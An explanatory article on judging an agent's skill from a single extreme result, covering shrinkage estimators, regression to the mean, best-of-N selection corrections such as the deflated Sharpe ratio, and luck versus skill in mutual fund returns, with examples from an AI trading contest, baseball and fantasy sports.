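# Inferring an agent's capability from a single extreme result in a noisy environment

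## What does one extraordinary result say about the agent that produced it?

Judging how good an agent is from one striking result, such as a fortune made or a contest won, is a problem of statistical inference. An agent here is a person or an AI system that chooses actions and receives a result, such as a fund manager, a chess player, or an AI agent (a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a browser or a trading account). Much of the useful statistics comes from sport, gambling and finance, where people have long staked money on such judgments.

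ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition* (2025) reports that an AI model, DeepSeek V3.1, turned $10,000 into $22,031 in nine days of cryptocurrency trading in October 2025. This may mean that the model trades well, or only that cryptocurrency prices can move a long way in nine days. The final balance is not enough to tell which, because a good trader and a reckless one can both reach it.

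A run is one complete attempt by an agent at a task or in an environment. Skill is the average result the agent would get over many runs, compared with a stated baseline such as the average contestant. Luck, good or bad, is the difference between the result of one run and the agent's own average. An observer sees only the sum of skill and luck. In a noisy environment, where luck varies so much that it can hide differences in skill, that sum may be nearly all luck.

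People who call an agent good may also mean that it is capable or reliable. Capability is what an agent can do at least sometimes under stated conditions, and one success can establish it. A program that has proved a theorem once can prove that theorem. But showing that an agent can sometimes succeed is uninformative when chance would do as well, since a trader who picks at random can also double the money sometimes. Reliability is how often the agent succeeds when it repeats the same task, and one success is very weak evidence of it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, to include robustness, the predictability of failures and the harm they do, but it starts with repetition. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues estimate a success rate p over several runs, and they score the agent's consistency as (2p − 1)², averaged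 over tasks. An agent that always solves the same five of ten tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while an agent that solves every task half the time scores 0, even though both succeed in half their attempts. Both could easily get five out of ten in a single pass through the tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

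### Skill plus luck

The standard model is a sum:

result = skill + luck

Suppose that skill varies across agents with variance τ² (variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread). Luck varies from run to run with variance σ², independently of skill. Results then have variance τ² + σ². When an agent lands some distance above the average, part of that distance is skill and part is luck, and over many such agents the two parts divide it in proportion to their variances. The best estimate is therefore

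estimated skill = group average + (result − group average) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it moves the estimate from the observed result toward the group average, and moves it further when the environment is noisier. Efron and Morris (1975) describe the rule in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* for the case where skill and luck both follow normal distributions (bell curves). In that case, no other estimate has a smaller average squared error.

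Suppose skill has a standard deviation of 1 point, luck has a standard deviation of 10, and an agent finishes a run 50 points above average. Skill accounts for 1/(1 + 100), or about 1%, of the variance in results, so the best estimate is that about 0.5 of the 50 points came from skill and the other 49.5 from luck. The run also barely reduces the uncertainty about the agent's skill, whose standard deviation falls from 1 point to about 0.995.

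Averaging over more runs makes the estimate of skill more reliable, because good and bad luck partly cancel. Over n independent runs, the variance of luck in the average falls to σ²/n. With 100 runs it drops from 100 to 1, and the multiplier rises to 0.5. An agent that averages 2 points above the group over 100 runs has an estimated skill of 1 point, twice the estimate for the agent with the single 50-point result. The runs must be independent, however, and a hundred trades that all profit from the same rise in the same coin are closer to one run than to a hundred.

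One result from one agent isn't enough to estimate how much skill varies between agents, so sports analysts estimate that spread from the whole league. *Quantifying luck vs. skill in sports* (2014), a blog post, reproduces a method from the baseball analysts Phil Birnbaum and Tom Tango that starts with the standard deviation of the teams' records. Since variances add, the method subtracts the variance that coin flips would produce and attributes the rest to skill. Over 160 games, coin flips alone give winning fractions a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the real records had a standard deviation of 0.07, the standard deviation of skill would be √(0.07² − 0.04²), or about 0.057.

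The multiplier therefore depends on who is competing as well as on the game. Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels remark in *The fair reward problem* (2019) that luck can become more decisive in super-elite competition. This follows from the formula, because τ² is small when the contestants are all about equally good, however good they are.

Sornette and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about assuming a bell curve. The physicist William Shockley studied research laboratories and found that the most productive people could be up to a hundred times as productive as the least. He explained this by proposing that the factors behind success multiply, so someone who is 50% better at each of ten sub-tasks ends up about 58 times as productive. If skill works this way, a few agents are far ahead of the rest, and a formula that assumes a bell curve shrinks their results too far toward the average.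 Under the assumptions of the worked example, a result 50 points above average should occur about once in three million runs, so an observer who sees one has some reason to doubt those assumptions.

### Regression to the mean

If the agent with the 50-point result runs again, its skill is the same, but its luck starts afresh with an average of zero. The best forecast for the second run is therefore the agent's estimated skill, 0.5 points above average, which is 49.5 points below the first result. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one because part of the extreme result was luck. Likewise, an agent that scores 50 points below average will probably do better on its next run, so anyone who intervened between the two runs can appear to have helped even if they had no effect.

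DeepSeek V3.1 had fallen back to $10,489 by the end of the contest, a week after its peak was reported, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. That single decline is no better as evidence than the high result before it. Baseball has cleaner data on regression to the mean.

Efron and Morris recorded the batting averages (hits divided by official at-bats) of 18 major-league players after 45 at-bats in the 1970 season, and compared each with the same player's average for the rest of the season. The averages of the top eight players all fell, and those of nine of the other ten rose. Munson of New York, next to last at .178, hit .316 from then on, better than anyone else in the group except Roberto Clemente. Efron and Morris estimated from the spread of the early averages that each player's distance from the group mean should be multiplied by about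 0.21, which implies that luck had nearly four times the variance of skill. Shrinking all the early averages toward the mean by that factor cut the total squared error of the forecasts from 17.56 to 5.01.

Shrinkage made the estimate for Clemente slightly worse. He started at .400, the formula gave .290, and he went on to hit .346. The formula treated him as one more draw from the group, although his earlier seasons had already shown him to be exceptional. Efron and Morris also tried a version that limits how far any single estimate can move, and it put him at .334 or .351, depending on the limit. An observer who knows something else about the agent should shrink the estimate toward what that knowledge suggests, and use the group average only when nothing else is known.

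### Coin flips and chess

The same inference can take the form of a comparison. How probable is this result from a skilled agent, and how probable is it from an unskilled one? The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and by Bayes' theorem

odds of skill after the result = odds of skill before it × likelihood ratio

Assume that one agent in 50 is skilled, with a true average 2 points above all the others. Because luck has a standard deviation of 10 points, the 50-point result is only about 2.7 times as probable from the skilled agent as from an unskilled one. It raises the chance that the agent is skilled from 2% to about 5%. Either kind of agent would almost never score 50, and the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. An average of 2 points over 100 runs looks less impressive but is stronger evidence, with a ratio of about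 7.4.

In a coin-flipping contest the ratio is exactly 1, because everyone has the same 1 in 1,024 chance of calling ten flips in a row correctly. The champion's streak therefore doesn't change the odds. The MIT engineer A. E. Hosoi says in theScore's *Skill matters in fantasy sports* that doing well at coin flips in February is "in no way predictive" of how someone will do in March.

Chess is very different from coin flipping. *Skill vs. Chance Quantification for Popular Card & Board Games* (2024) treats it as the benchmark closest to a pure game of skill, and uses Elo ratings, which chess federations compute from past results, as a proxy for players' skill. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 800 points below an opponent can expect about one point from a hundred games, while an equally rated player can expect fifty. Leaving draws aside, a win over a grandmaster is therefore about 50 times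 as probable for a player of the same strength as for one rated 800 points lower, and two wins in a row are about 2,500 times as probable. Attributing those wins to luck would be a mistake, the opposite of crediting a coin-flipping champion with skill.

Most environments mix skill and chance. *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games* (2020) examines a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which a coin flip sometimes decides the outcome. As the coin decides more games, the share of the variance that comes from chance rises to 1. If a coin decided nine in ten chess games, the grandmaster's equal would still win 50% of games against the grandmaster, but the much weaker player would win about 45%. A single win would then favour the stronger player over the weaker one as its source by only 1.1 to 1.

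Luck and skill can vary independently. *Ludometrics* (2018) points out that poker has plenty of both and tic-tac-toe has little of either. The outcome of one poker hand is close to arbitrary, but a long record can separate good players from bad ones.

*Luck and the Law* (Getty, Li and colleagues, 2018) measures how long a record must be for skill to matter as much as luck in daily fantasy sports, where people pick imaginary teams of real athletes and score points from how those athletes perform that day. The paper compares each participant's share of wins in the first half of a season with their share in the second half. Its index is 1 − B/A, where B is the spread of the differences between the two halves and A is the spread of participants' overall records around an even split, both scaled by the noise expected from the number of games played. The index is near 0 for coin flips and approaches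 1 when the halves agree. In expectation it has the same form as the shrinkage multiplier, so skill and luck weigh equally when the index is one half. Participants reached that point after roughly 5 games of fantasy basketball but only after about 40 of fantasy hockey. Basketball also rewards skill more than hockey does in the real sports, and the paper attributes this to the number of scoring chances, since one lucky shot can decide a game with few goals.

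### Three ways to be wrong

An extreme result can mislead an observer about an agent's capability if it was lucky, if somebody picked it from many results, or if someone or something else produced it. Luck is the simplest of these to deal with, by running the agent again, several times if possible. The average of the new runs shows how much of the first result was repeatable.

Selection is harder to see, because the evidence for it is often missing. To judge a result, an observer needs to know how many attempts it was chosen from, counting all the runs, agents or versions, including those that nobody reported. A one-in-a-thousand result is remarkable from an agent that the observer named in advance, but ordinary as the best of a thousand attempts. One can calculate how good the best of any number of attempts should look. Survivorship bias, the error of judging only from the cases that remain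 visible after failures have disappeared, makes the number of attempts look smaller than it was. Getty and colleagues found that fantasy players tended to quit after a string of losses, so anyone who looked only at active players would have missed many of the losers. Quitting also distorted the records of people who had played only a few games, and the researchers had to discard everyone's last five games before they could compare groups.

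The remaining error is to credit the agent with what others contributed. Sornette and colleagues describe markets in which people imitate one another, so that a product with a small accidental lead can end up dominating. Much of the success that admirers attribute to the maker then comes from the buyers' imitation. They also observe that much of a child's luck is due to the parent's merit. Repeated runs do not expose this error if the agent has the same help every time. An heir who could start over a hundred times with the same inheritance would end up rich nearly every time, and the inheritance would count as skill in the skill-plus-luck model.

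Replacing an agent's choices while leaving everything else unchanged shows how much those choices contributed. Getty and colleagues had a computer assemble 100 random line-ups for each day of competition, under the same salary cap that the human players faced, to show what results would look like without skill. If the players' choices had added nothing, their line-ups would have beaten the random ones 50% of the time, however many points their athletes scored. When the random line-ups matched typical salaries for each position, the human line-ups beat them 68% of the time in hockey and 95% of the time in basketball.

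## How good does the luckiest of many look, and can its record be corrected?

Suppose that N unskilled agents choose at random and that each has probability p of reaching some impressive result. Each misses it with probability 1 − p. If their luck is independent, all N miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, so

chance that at least one reaches the result = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In the coin-flipping contest, where p is 1/1,024, the chance that somebody calls all ten flips correctly is 9% among 100 people, 63% among 1,024, and nearly 100% among 10,000.

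The formula fails when the agents' luck is correlated. If 1,024 people all copy one person's calls, they succeed or fail together, and the chance that anybody succeeds drops to 1 in 1,024. If each of them instead writes down a different one of the 1,024 possible sequences, one of them is certain to be right. The expected number of successes is one in every case. For normally distributed results, Slepian's lemma shows that the more correlated the results are, the lower the best of them tends to be. *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio* (Pav, 2019) applies this lemma to investment. Traders who all hold the same coin resemble the copiers, in that usually none of them looks brilliant but occasionally they all do.

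### The expected best of N

If luck follows a bell curve, the average size of the best result is also easy to calculate. Let Φ(x) be the chance that one draw from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below x. The chance that all N draws fall below x is Φ(x)^N. This is the distribution of the best draw, and its average is 1.27 for 6 draws, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000.

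After nine days, DeepSeek V3.1 was leading the cryptocurrency contest between six AI models. Even if all six had traded at random and independently, the leader's expected result would have been 1.27 standard deviations above the average. In the earlier example, where luck had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 100 unskilled agents would finish about 25 points above the average. But the expected best result grows slowly with the number of attempts, N. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) gives an upper bound of √(2 ln N) standard deviations, so even with a million attempts the expected best is at most 5.3 standard deviations above the average.

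This bound depends heavily on the bell curve. Sornette and colleagues describe how chance produces much more extreme outcomes when growth is proportional to size, as it is for invested wealth. Lucky factors then multiply instead of adding up, and under a few further conditions they produce a power law, in which a small fraction of the population holds most of the total.

A rough calculation shows how much fat tails raise the best result among unskilled agents. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is a common stand-in for fat-tailed market returns. When it is rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the median best of 1,000 draws is 6.7, compared with 3.2 for the standard normal distribution. For 10,000 draws, it is 14.5, compared with 3.8. An observer who wrongly assumed a normal distribution would put the chance of a given agent reaching 6.7 or more at less than one in ten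 billion and rule out luck, although 6.7 is typical for the best of 1,000 unskilled agents.

Borrowing spreads the results further apart. If 1,000 unskilled traders each start with $10,000 and trade for a year without borrowing, in a market with no upward trend and a yearly volatility of 20%, the best typically ends with about $18,600. If they all borrow enough to hold positions worth five times their own money, and keep adjusting to that ratio, the best typically ends with about $148,000. The average is still $10,000, and the median trader has lost almost 40%. These figures ignore fees and interest and assume that returns compound continuously.

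### A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2.5

The Sharpe ratio is the average return in excess of a risk-free asset, such as a government note, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. Investors often use it because borrowing multiplies both by the same factor, which leaves the ratio unchanged. They usually quote it per year, by multiplying a daily ratio by √252, for the 252 trading days in a year.

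Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues (2019) point out in *Testing Sharpe ratio* that the Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of returns is the t-statistic. An annual ratio estimated from one year of data therefore has a standard error of about 1, whether the returns are daily or monthly. The one-year ratios of 100 independent strategies with no skill are then distributed roughly like 100 draws from a standard normal distribution, and the best should be about 2.5.

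Suppose a strategist backtests 100 strategies (simulates them on past prices), all with a true Sharpe ratio of zero, and reports only the best, which scored 2.5. For a single strategy chosen in advance, the probability of scoring 2.5 or more by luck (the p-value) would be 0.62%. Benhamou and colleagues call this the "luck percentage" and its complement the "skill percentage", which would make the strategy 99.4% skill. This misreads the p-value even for a single strategy, because a p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if there is no skill, not the probability that there is no skill.

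The oldest correction is the Bonferroni adjustment, which multiplies the p-value by the number of attempts and caps it at 1. The chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their chances, so the adjustment is valid however the attempts are correlated. In the example it gives 100 × 0.0062 = 0.62. The Šidák adjustment replaces the p-value p with 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of attempts. It is exact for independent attempts and gives 0.46. By either calculation, 2.5 is an ordinary result for the best of 100. The best result would have to be about 3.3 to bring the adjusted p-value down to 5%.

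Harvey (2013) proposes reducing the reported Sharpe ratio, by what it calls a "haircut", to account for the other tests. If the strategist had tried only ten strategies, the Bonferroni p-value would be 0.062. A strategy tested alone would have the same p-value with a ratio of 1.54, so the haircut would be nearly 40%.

Bonferroni becomes too strict when the strategies are positively correlated, because 100 similar strategies offer fewer than 100 independent chances. Pav derives a fix for the case where every pair has the same correlation ρ. With the results in units of their standard error, and a true value of zero for every strategy, it amounts to

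adjusted result = (best − group average) / √(1 − ρ) + group average / √(1 − ρ + Nρ)

Suppose that ρ, the correlation between strategies, is 0.5. If the 100 strategies averaged zero, their shared luck was neutral that year. The winner's 2.5 then becomes 3.54, and its Bonferroni p-value falls to 0.02, because finishing so far ahead of such similar strategies would be surprising. If they averaged 1 because they all rode the same rising market, the adjusted result is only 2.12, which is ordinary for the best of 100. Outsiders who see only the winner can't tell these situations apart.

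### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for two things at once, the selection of the best attempt and returns that do not follow a bell curve. Their method replaces the usual hurdle of zero with the Sharpe ratio that the best of N unskilled strategies would be likely to show:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + (kurt − 1) × SR² / 4)]

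V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across attempts, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The bracketed expression in the first line approximates the expected best of N, and is slightly high for small N (it gives 1.57 for ten, where the exact value is 1.54). SR is the ratio per period and T is the number of periods. Skew measures how lopsided the returns are, and kurt (kurtosis) measures how heavy their tails are; for a bell curve they are 0 and 3. Frequent small gains with rare large losses produce negative skew, which lowers the score of a strategy whose SR exceeds the hurdle.

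In the example, the annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 is equivalent to 0.157 per day, just below the hurdle of 0.159 for 100 attempts. With 252 normally distributed daily returns, the deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.49. It would have been 0.99 if there had been only one attempt and the hurdle were zero.

The 0.49 is one minus the p-value of a rough test against the hurdle, not a 49% chance of skill. The test is rough because the formula allows for the full uncertainty of a single ratio, while the best of 100 draws varies much less than a single draw (its standard deviation is about 0.43). A score of 0.95 therefore requires a Sharpe ratio of about 4.2 from the best of 100, well above the 3.3 that Bonferroni requires. At that threshold, unskilled strategies will almost never pass, but many skilled ones will fail too.

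*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a trading study, had 139 days of test data and 545 trials on its ledger when the researchers evaluated the strategies they had registered in advance. This put the hurdle for one strategy at 0.26 per day, equivalent to more than 4 per year, and none of the portfolios came near it. For later exploratory portfolios, the researchers counted all 1,620 trials then on the ledger, which raised the hurdle further.

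Longer records lower it. Bailey and colleagues calculate a minimum backtest length, the number of years needed to keep the expected best of N unskilled strategies down to a chosen Sharpe ratio:

minimum years ≈ (expected best of N / chosen ratio)²

With five years of data, a researcher who tries more than 45 independent configurations should expect at least one to have a Sharpe ratio of 1 or more, even if none of them has any skill. With 100 configurations, the researcher would need a little over six years of data to avoid this.

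The hurdle also assumes independent attempts. *VST* (2026), which describes a system for finding investment signals, selected the top 20 of 852 candidate portfolios. All 20 had Sharpe ratios between 1.50 and 1.98 on the development data, and 47 of the 852 cleared the hurdle. The paper takes this as a sign that the selection was not pure noise, since independent luck would put only about one portfolio above the hurdle. It also acknowledges that the portfolios are correlated, which makes the calculated hurdle too high. But correlation also makes the count of 47 weaker evidence, because one lucky bet shared by 47 portfolios would produce the same count. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) accounts for correlation by replacing the raw number of trials with an estimated number of effectively independent trials.

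### Does the search pick winners that last?

The deflated ratio concerns one winner. One can also examine the search that produced it by checking whether strategies that rank first in one part of the data still do well in another. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2017) quantifies this check. Overfitting here means tuning a strategy to accidents of the past that will not recur.

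A software version of the method, fynance's *pbo*, divides the history into 16 consecutive blocks by default and chooses eight of them in every possible way, which gives 12,870 splits. For each split, it finds the strategy that did best in the chosen eight blocks and ranks it against the others in the remaining eight. If the winner among 100 strategies ranks 30th from the bottom there, its relative rank r is 30/101, or 0.30, and ln(r/(1 − r)) is −0.86. A negative value means the winner did worse than the median strategy in the blocks not used to select it. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits with a negative value.

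For the 100 unskilled strategies, the probability of overfitting averages about 50% if returns are independent over time, because coming first in one half then doesn't predict a strategy's rank in the other. A value near zero means the ranking persists, but the winner may still lose money. If all 100 strategies lose but one consistently loses least, the probability of overfitting is zero. The method doesn't need a separate count of attempts, but it does need the full return history of every strategy, including those the researcher abandoned.

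### Estimating the winner's true skill

A low p-value does not tell an investor how good the winner is. Bradley Efron, whose baseball forecasts with Morris showed the value of shrinkage, later applied a formula that he credited to the statistician Maurice Tweedie. With results z in units of their standard error,

expected skill given z = z + slope of log p(z) at z

where p(z) is the density of observed results across the whole group. As *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* explains in the setting of genetics, the formula needs no knowledge of how true values are distributed. It does assume that the noise is normal. Users estimate p(z) by sorting all the results into bins of equal width, counting them and fitting a smooth curve.

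If none of the 100 strategies has skill, their results follow the standard normal curve, whose log density has slope −z. The estimate for the winner is 2.5 − 2.5 = 0, which is correct. If true Sharpe ratios instead vary normally around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the slope is −z/1.25 and the estimate is 0.5, the same as the shrinkage formula gives. The two formulas give different estimates when skill is rare but large. Suppose that 95% of strategies have a true ratio of 0 and 5% have a true ratio of 3. For a result of 2.5, the slope-based formula then gives an expected true ratio of about 1.5, which is an average over strategies whose true ratios are either 0 or 3. This formula uses the shape of the distribution of results instead of N. That shape is hardest to estimate near the winner, where there are few other results.

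*Inference on Winners* takes a different route and assumes nothing about the spread of skill. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, treat each result as a normal draw around its true value, with known variances and correlations. The reported result is the highest, so it must exceed the runner-up's. Given the runner-up's score, the winner's score follows a normal curve with everything below that score cut off. The corrected estimate is the true value that would put the observed score at the median of this truncated curve. For independent results with a standard error of 1, it is the μ that solves

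1 − Φ(winner − μ) = ½ × [1 − Φ(runner-up − μ)]

The estimate is then equally likely to be too high or too low, whichever strategy wins. In the example, the second best of 100 unskilled strategies should score about 2.15, which gives an estimate of 0.78 for the winner. If the runner-up had scored only 1.5, the estimate would be 2.19, close to the uncorrected figure, because selection inflates the winner's score very little when its lead is clear. If the runner-up had scored 2.4, the estimate would be about −4.3.

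That last estimate is not credible. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that their conditional method is imprecise when there is no clear winner, and they offer alternatives that are valid on average over possible winners. One is to widen the confidence interval until it would cover all 100 true values at once. For the 2.5, this gives a range from about −1 to 6, which includes the true value of zero. The conventional 95% interval, from 0.54 to 4.46, excludes it, and when 100 equally good strategies compete, such an interval covers the winner's true value only 8% of the time. They also construct a hybrid, which rules out absurd estimates by applying the conditional method within a wide interval of this kind.

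In data from an experiment that compared how much money different offers to match donations raised for a charity, the corrected estimate for the best offer was below the lower end of its conventional confidence interval.

Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, compared several of these estimators in 60,000 simulated searches, with 10 to 2,500 strategies and between six months and eight years of daily returns. He measured how well each estimate ranked the chosen strategies by their true Sharpe ratios, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The uncorrected ratio scored 0.21. Subtracting the expected maximum, which is the hurdle used in the deflated ratio, scored 0.62. The conditional median scored 0.23, barely better than no correction, because it gave extreme values when the best strategy only narrowly beat the runner-up.

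The James–Stein estimator did best, at 0.76. It is the shrinkage rule from the baseball example, with the amount of shrinkage estimated from the group:

multiplier = 1 − (N − 2) × (noise variance) / (sum of squared distances from the group average)

If the 100 one-year ratios average zero and have a variance of 1, as noise alone would produce, the multiplier is 1 − 98/99, which shrinks the winner's 2.5 to about 0.03. Pav recommends this estimator partly for its simplicity.

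His ranking may not be final. He simulated bell-shaped, uniform and two-valued distributions of skill, but did not test the hybrid that Andrews and colleagues designed for close races. They found that corrections which assume normally distributed true values reduced the bias in estimates of economic mobility across American neighbourhoods but did not remove it. When the returns of any two strategies had a correlation above 0.75, the uncorrected ratio ranked the winners better than James–Stein did (0.46 against 0.32), because shared luck lifts every strategy equally without changing their order. No method worked well when true skill hardly varied, and James–Stein scored only 0.17 when the standard deviation of true annual ratios was below 0.25.

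### The missing denominator

All of these methods need the number of losers, the spread of their results, or the gap between the winner and the runner-up. The strategist may have this information, but an outsider usually doesn't. Bailey and colleagues complain that financial analysts rarely report how many configurations they tried. The table shows how the verdict on a one-year Sharpe ratio of 2.5 depends on that number, assuming independent attempts and normally distributed returns.

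| Number of attempts | Expected best with no skill | Bonferroni p-value | Šidák p-value | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1 | more than 0.999 | 0.09 |

With ten attempts the result is borderline, and with 1,000 it is worse than luck alone should have produced. The last row is hardly believable, because the best of 10,000 independent unskilled attempts would almost never be as low as 2.5. Either the attempts were highly correlated, there were far fewer of them, or the reported strategy was not the best. An outsider can also calculate that about 110 attempts would give luck an even chance of reaching 2.5, and a computer can run that many in minutes.

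A complete record of attempts helps correct for luck. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) studies trading strategies devised by language models. Its software logs every distinct strategy evaluation, including each round of refinement, and takes N and V from the log instead of from an author's estimate. Such a log covers only one team's search. If 50 teams run similar searches and the public hears only from the luckiest, the relevant number of attempts is closer to the total for all 50. The same applies when an AI developer tests several private variants of a model and publishes the best score. Researchers who can see a whole population of funds can also estimate the false discovery rate, the share of apparent winners that were merely lucky.

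### Running the winner again

A second run by the chosen winner gives a result free of the first one's upward bias, however many rivals the first round had, because the new luck played no part in the observer's choice. In the example, the strategy that scored 2.5 has an expected ratio of zero in the following year. Because the observer chose this one agent before the second run, N is 1 and the ordinary p-value is valid for that run.

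Data held back from the original search can serve the same purpose, but only if the search never used them. Bailey and colleagues doubt that this is usually the case, since the researcher often had access to the full sample. Someone who checks 100 strategies against the same held-out year and reports the one that passes has only moved the selection to a different year. Bailey and colleagues cite Leinweber and Sisk as a better example. They presented an investment strategy at a conference and announced that in six months they would publish its results on data that did not yet exist. The commitment to publish is essential, because a fresh run that becomes public only if it succeeds is another selected result.

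Splitting the existing data in half, using one half to pick the winner and the other to measure it, also removes the bias. Andrews and colleagues object that this wastes information, because the choice and the estimate each use only half the data. They construct procedures that are still valid and more precise than conventional splitting, but these require the results of all the candidates. An outsider with a single fresh run doesn't need those results.

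A fresh run is unbiased but just as noisy as the first. With one more year of trading, the standard error of the estimated Sharpe ratio is again about 1. A strategy with a true ratio of 1, which most investors would be glad to have, has only a 26% chance of passing a 5% test in that year. It would need about six years of new data to have an 80% chance.

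## How do researchers tell skilled fund managers from lucky ones?

The Schroder Ultra Fund, an American mutual fund, returned 107% a year over the three years to the end of 2001, the best record among about 6,000 funds. In *Can Mutual Fund “Stars” Really Pick Stocks?*, Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2005) ask whether such a record is evidence of skill, since some fund would come first even if no manager had any skill. A mutual fund manager invests the pooled savings of many people. Thousands of managers do this job and most funds report their returns every month, so finance has unusually good data on skill and luck.

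### Alpha and its t-statistic

A fund can earn a high return without any contribution from its manager, because the whole market rose or because one class of stocks did well. Researchers therefore estimate what a passive portfolio with the same exposures would have earned, and call the remainder alpha. They obtain it from a regression on monthly returns:

fund − cash = alpha + b × (market − cash) + s × size + h × value + m × momentum + residual

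Cash here means short-term US government bills. The size factor is the return on small companies minus the return on large ones. The value factor is the return on stocks that are cheap relative to the company's accounting value minus the return on expensive ones. Momentum is the return on recent winners minus the return on recent losers. The regression finds the slopes b, s, h and m that best fit the fund's monthly returns. Alpha is the intercept, the average return that these exposures don't explain. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, mainly use a three-factor version without momentum. The four-factor version comes from Mark Carhart.

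The choice of factors affects who looks skilled. Between 1984 and 2006 the value factor averaged 0.40% a month, so a fund with a slope of 0.5 on that factor earned about 2.4% a year from its tilt toward cheap stocks. Any investor could have earned the same return by buying a broad basket of cheap stocks, but in a regression on the market alone it would look like the manager's skill. When Fama and French used the market as the only factor, they found seemingly strong evidence that some managers more than earned back their costs, but the evidence was much weaker when they included the other factors.

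The t-statistic is the estimated alpha divided by its standard error, which is roughly the fund's residual volatility (the yearly standard deviation of the part of its returns that the factors do not explain) divided by the square root of the number of years. Suppose a manager has a true alpha of 2% a year and the fund's residual volatility is 6%. After T years the expected t-statistic is

2 / (6 / √T) = √T / 3

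The expected t-statistic reaches 2, the usual threshold for statistical significance, after 36 years. At that point the manager has only a 50% chance of passing, because the estimate is as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. For an 80% chance, the manager would need about 73 years. The funds that Fama and French studied had records of 112 months on average, and the standard error of their alphas averaged 3.4% a year.

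### Funds that disappear

Funds close or merge into others, usually after poor results, and a database that lists only current funds omits them. Elton, Gruber and Blake, in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (1996), followed funds that existed at the end of 1976, including those that later merged into others. They found that the average alpha of the survivors was about 0.9% a year higher than that of all the funds, nearly half of the 2% in the example above.

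Survivorship bias grows with the length of the record, because funds tend to disappear after several bad years rather than just one. Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues measured it in *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002) at 0.07% a year in one-year samples and about 1% a year in samples longer than 15 years. The five-year windows that Kosowski and colleagues examined fit this pattern, with funds that survived all 60 months having alphas about 0.2 percentage points a year above the average for all funds.

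When failed funds are missing from the data, winners can also appear to keep winning, even if none of them has any skill. Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues explained this effect in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (1992). Suppose that no fund has any skill, that luck has a standard deviation of 5% a year in cautious funds and 15% in risky ones, and that a fund is dropped from the database if it trails its benchmark by more than 10% in any year. Among funds that survive both years, the cautious ones beat the benchmark by an average of 0.3% each year and the risky ones by 6.4%. Most of the first year's big winners are risky funds, so as a group the surviving winners also do well in the second year.

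The direction of this effect depends on how funds disappear. If a fund disappears only after two or more bad years, then a first-year loser still in the database has probably recovered, so past losers look better than they should. Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues found that in real data, looking only at survivors weakened the evidence for persistence.

Fund companies also commonly give new funds seed money to build up a record, and open them to the public only if the returns are attractive. Databases then include the private records of the funds that opened and nothing about the others. To reduce this incubation bias, Fama and French include a fund in their tests only once its assets have reached $5 million in 2006 dollars.

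### Do last year's winners win again?

The simplest test for skill is to rank funds by their returns in one period and track their returns in the next. Carhart did this in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (1997), sorting funds into ten groups by their return over the previous year. The top group then beat the bottom group by about 8 percentage points a year, but Carhart attributed 4.6 of those points to the size and momentum of the stocks the funds held. A year's best funds tend to own that year's best stocks, which on average continue to do well for a while. Differences in expenses and trading costs explained another 1.7 points.

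Fama and French object that such tests have little chance of finding skill, because rankings based on short records mostly reflect luck. Suppose true alphas have a standard deviation of 1.25% a year across funds, and one year's luck has a standard deviation of 6%. The top tenth of funds then finish about 10.8 points above average, but the shrinkage formula gives them an expected lead of only 0.45 points the next year. A difference that small is hard to detect and easily hidden by differences in the funds' fees.

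The same problem affects the persistence scorecards of the index company S&P Dow Jones Indices, which count how many funds in the top quarter stay there. If results are pure luck, 25% stay for one more year and 1 in 256 stays for four more years in a row. With the level of skill in the example above, the one-year figure would rise only to about 27%. One would therefore expect hardly any funds to stay on top for five years, whether or not some managers have a little skill.

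Kosowski and colleagues found persistence among the top tenth of funds, even after adjusting for all four factors. They disagreed with Carhart mainly because they used a different method to calculate how far luck alone could have spread the results.

### A simulated world in which every alpha is zero

Before costs, alpha is a zero-sum game. All investors together own the market, so if passive investors earn the market return, active investors as a group must earn it too. Fama and French found that the money in active US stock funds, taken together, earned an alpha close to zero before expenses and between −0.8% and −1.0% a year after them. Some managers could still be good, with their gains offset by the losses of bad ones.

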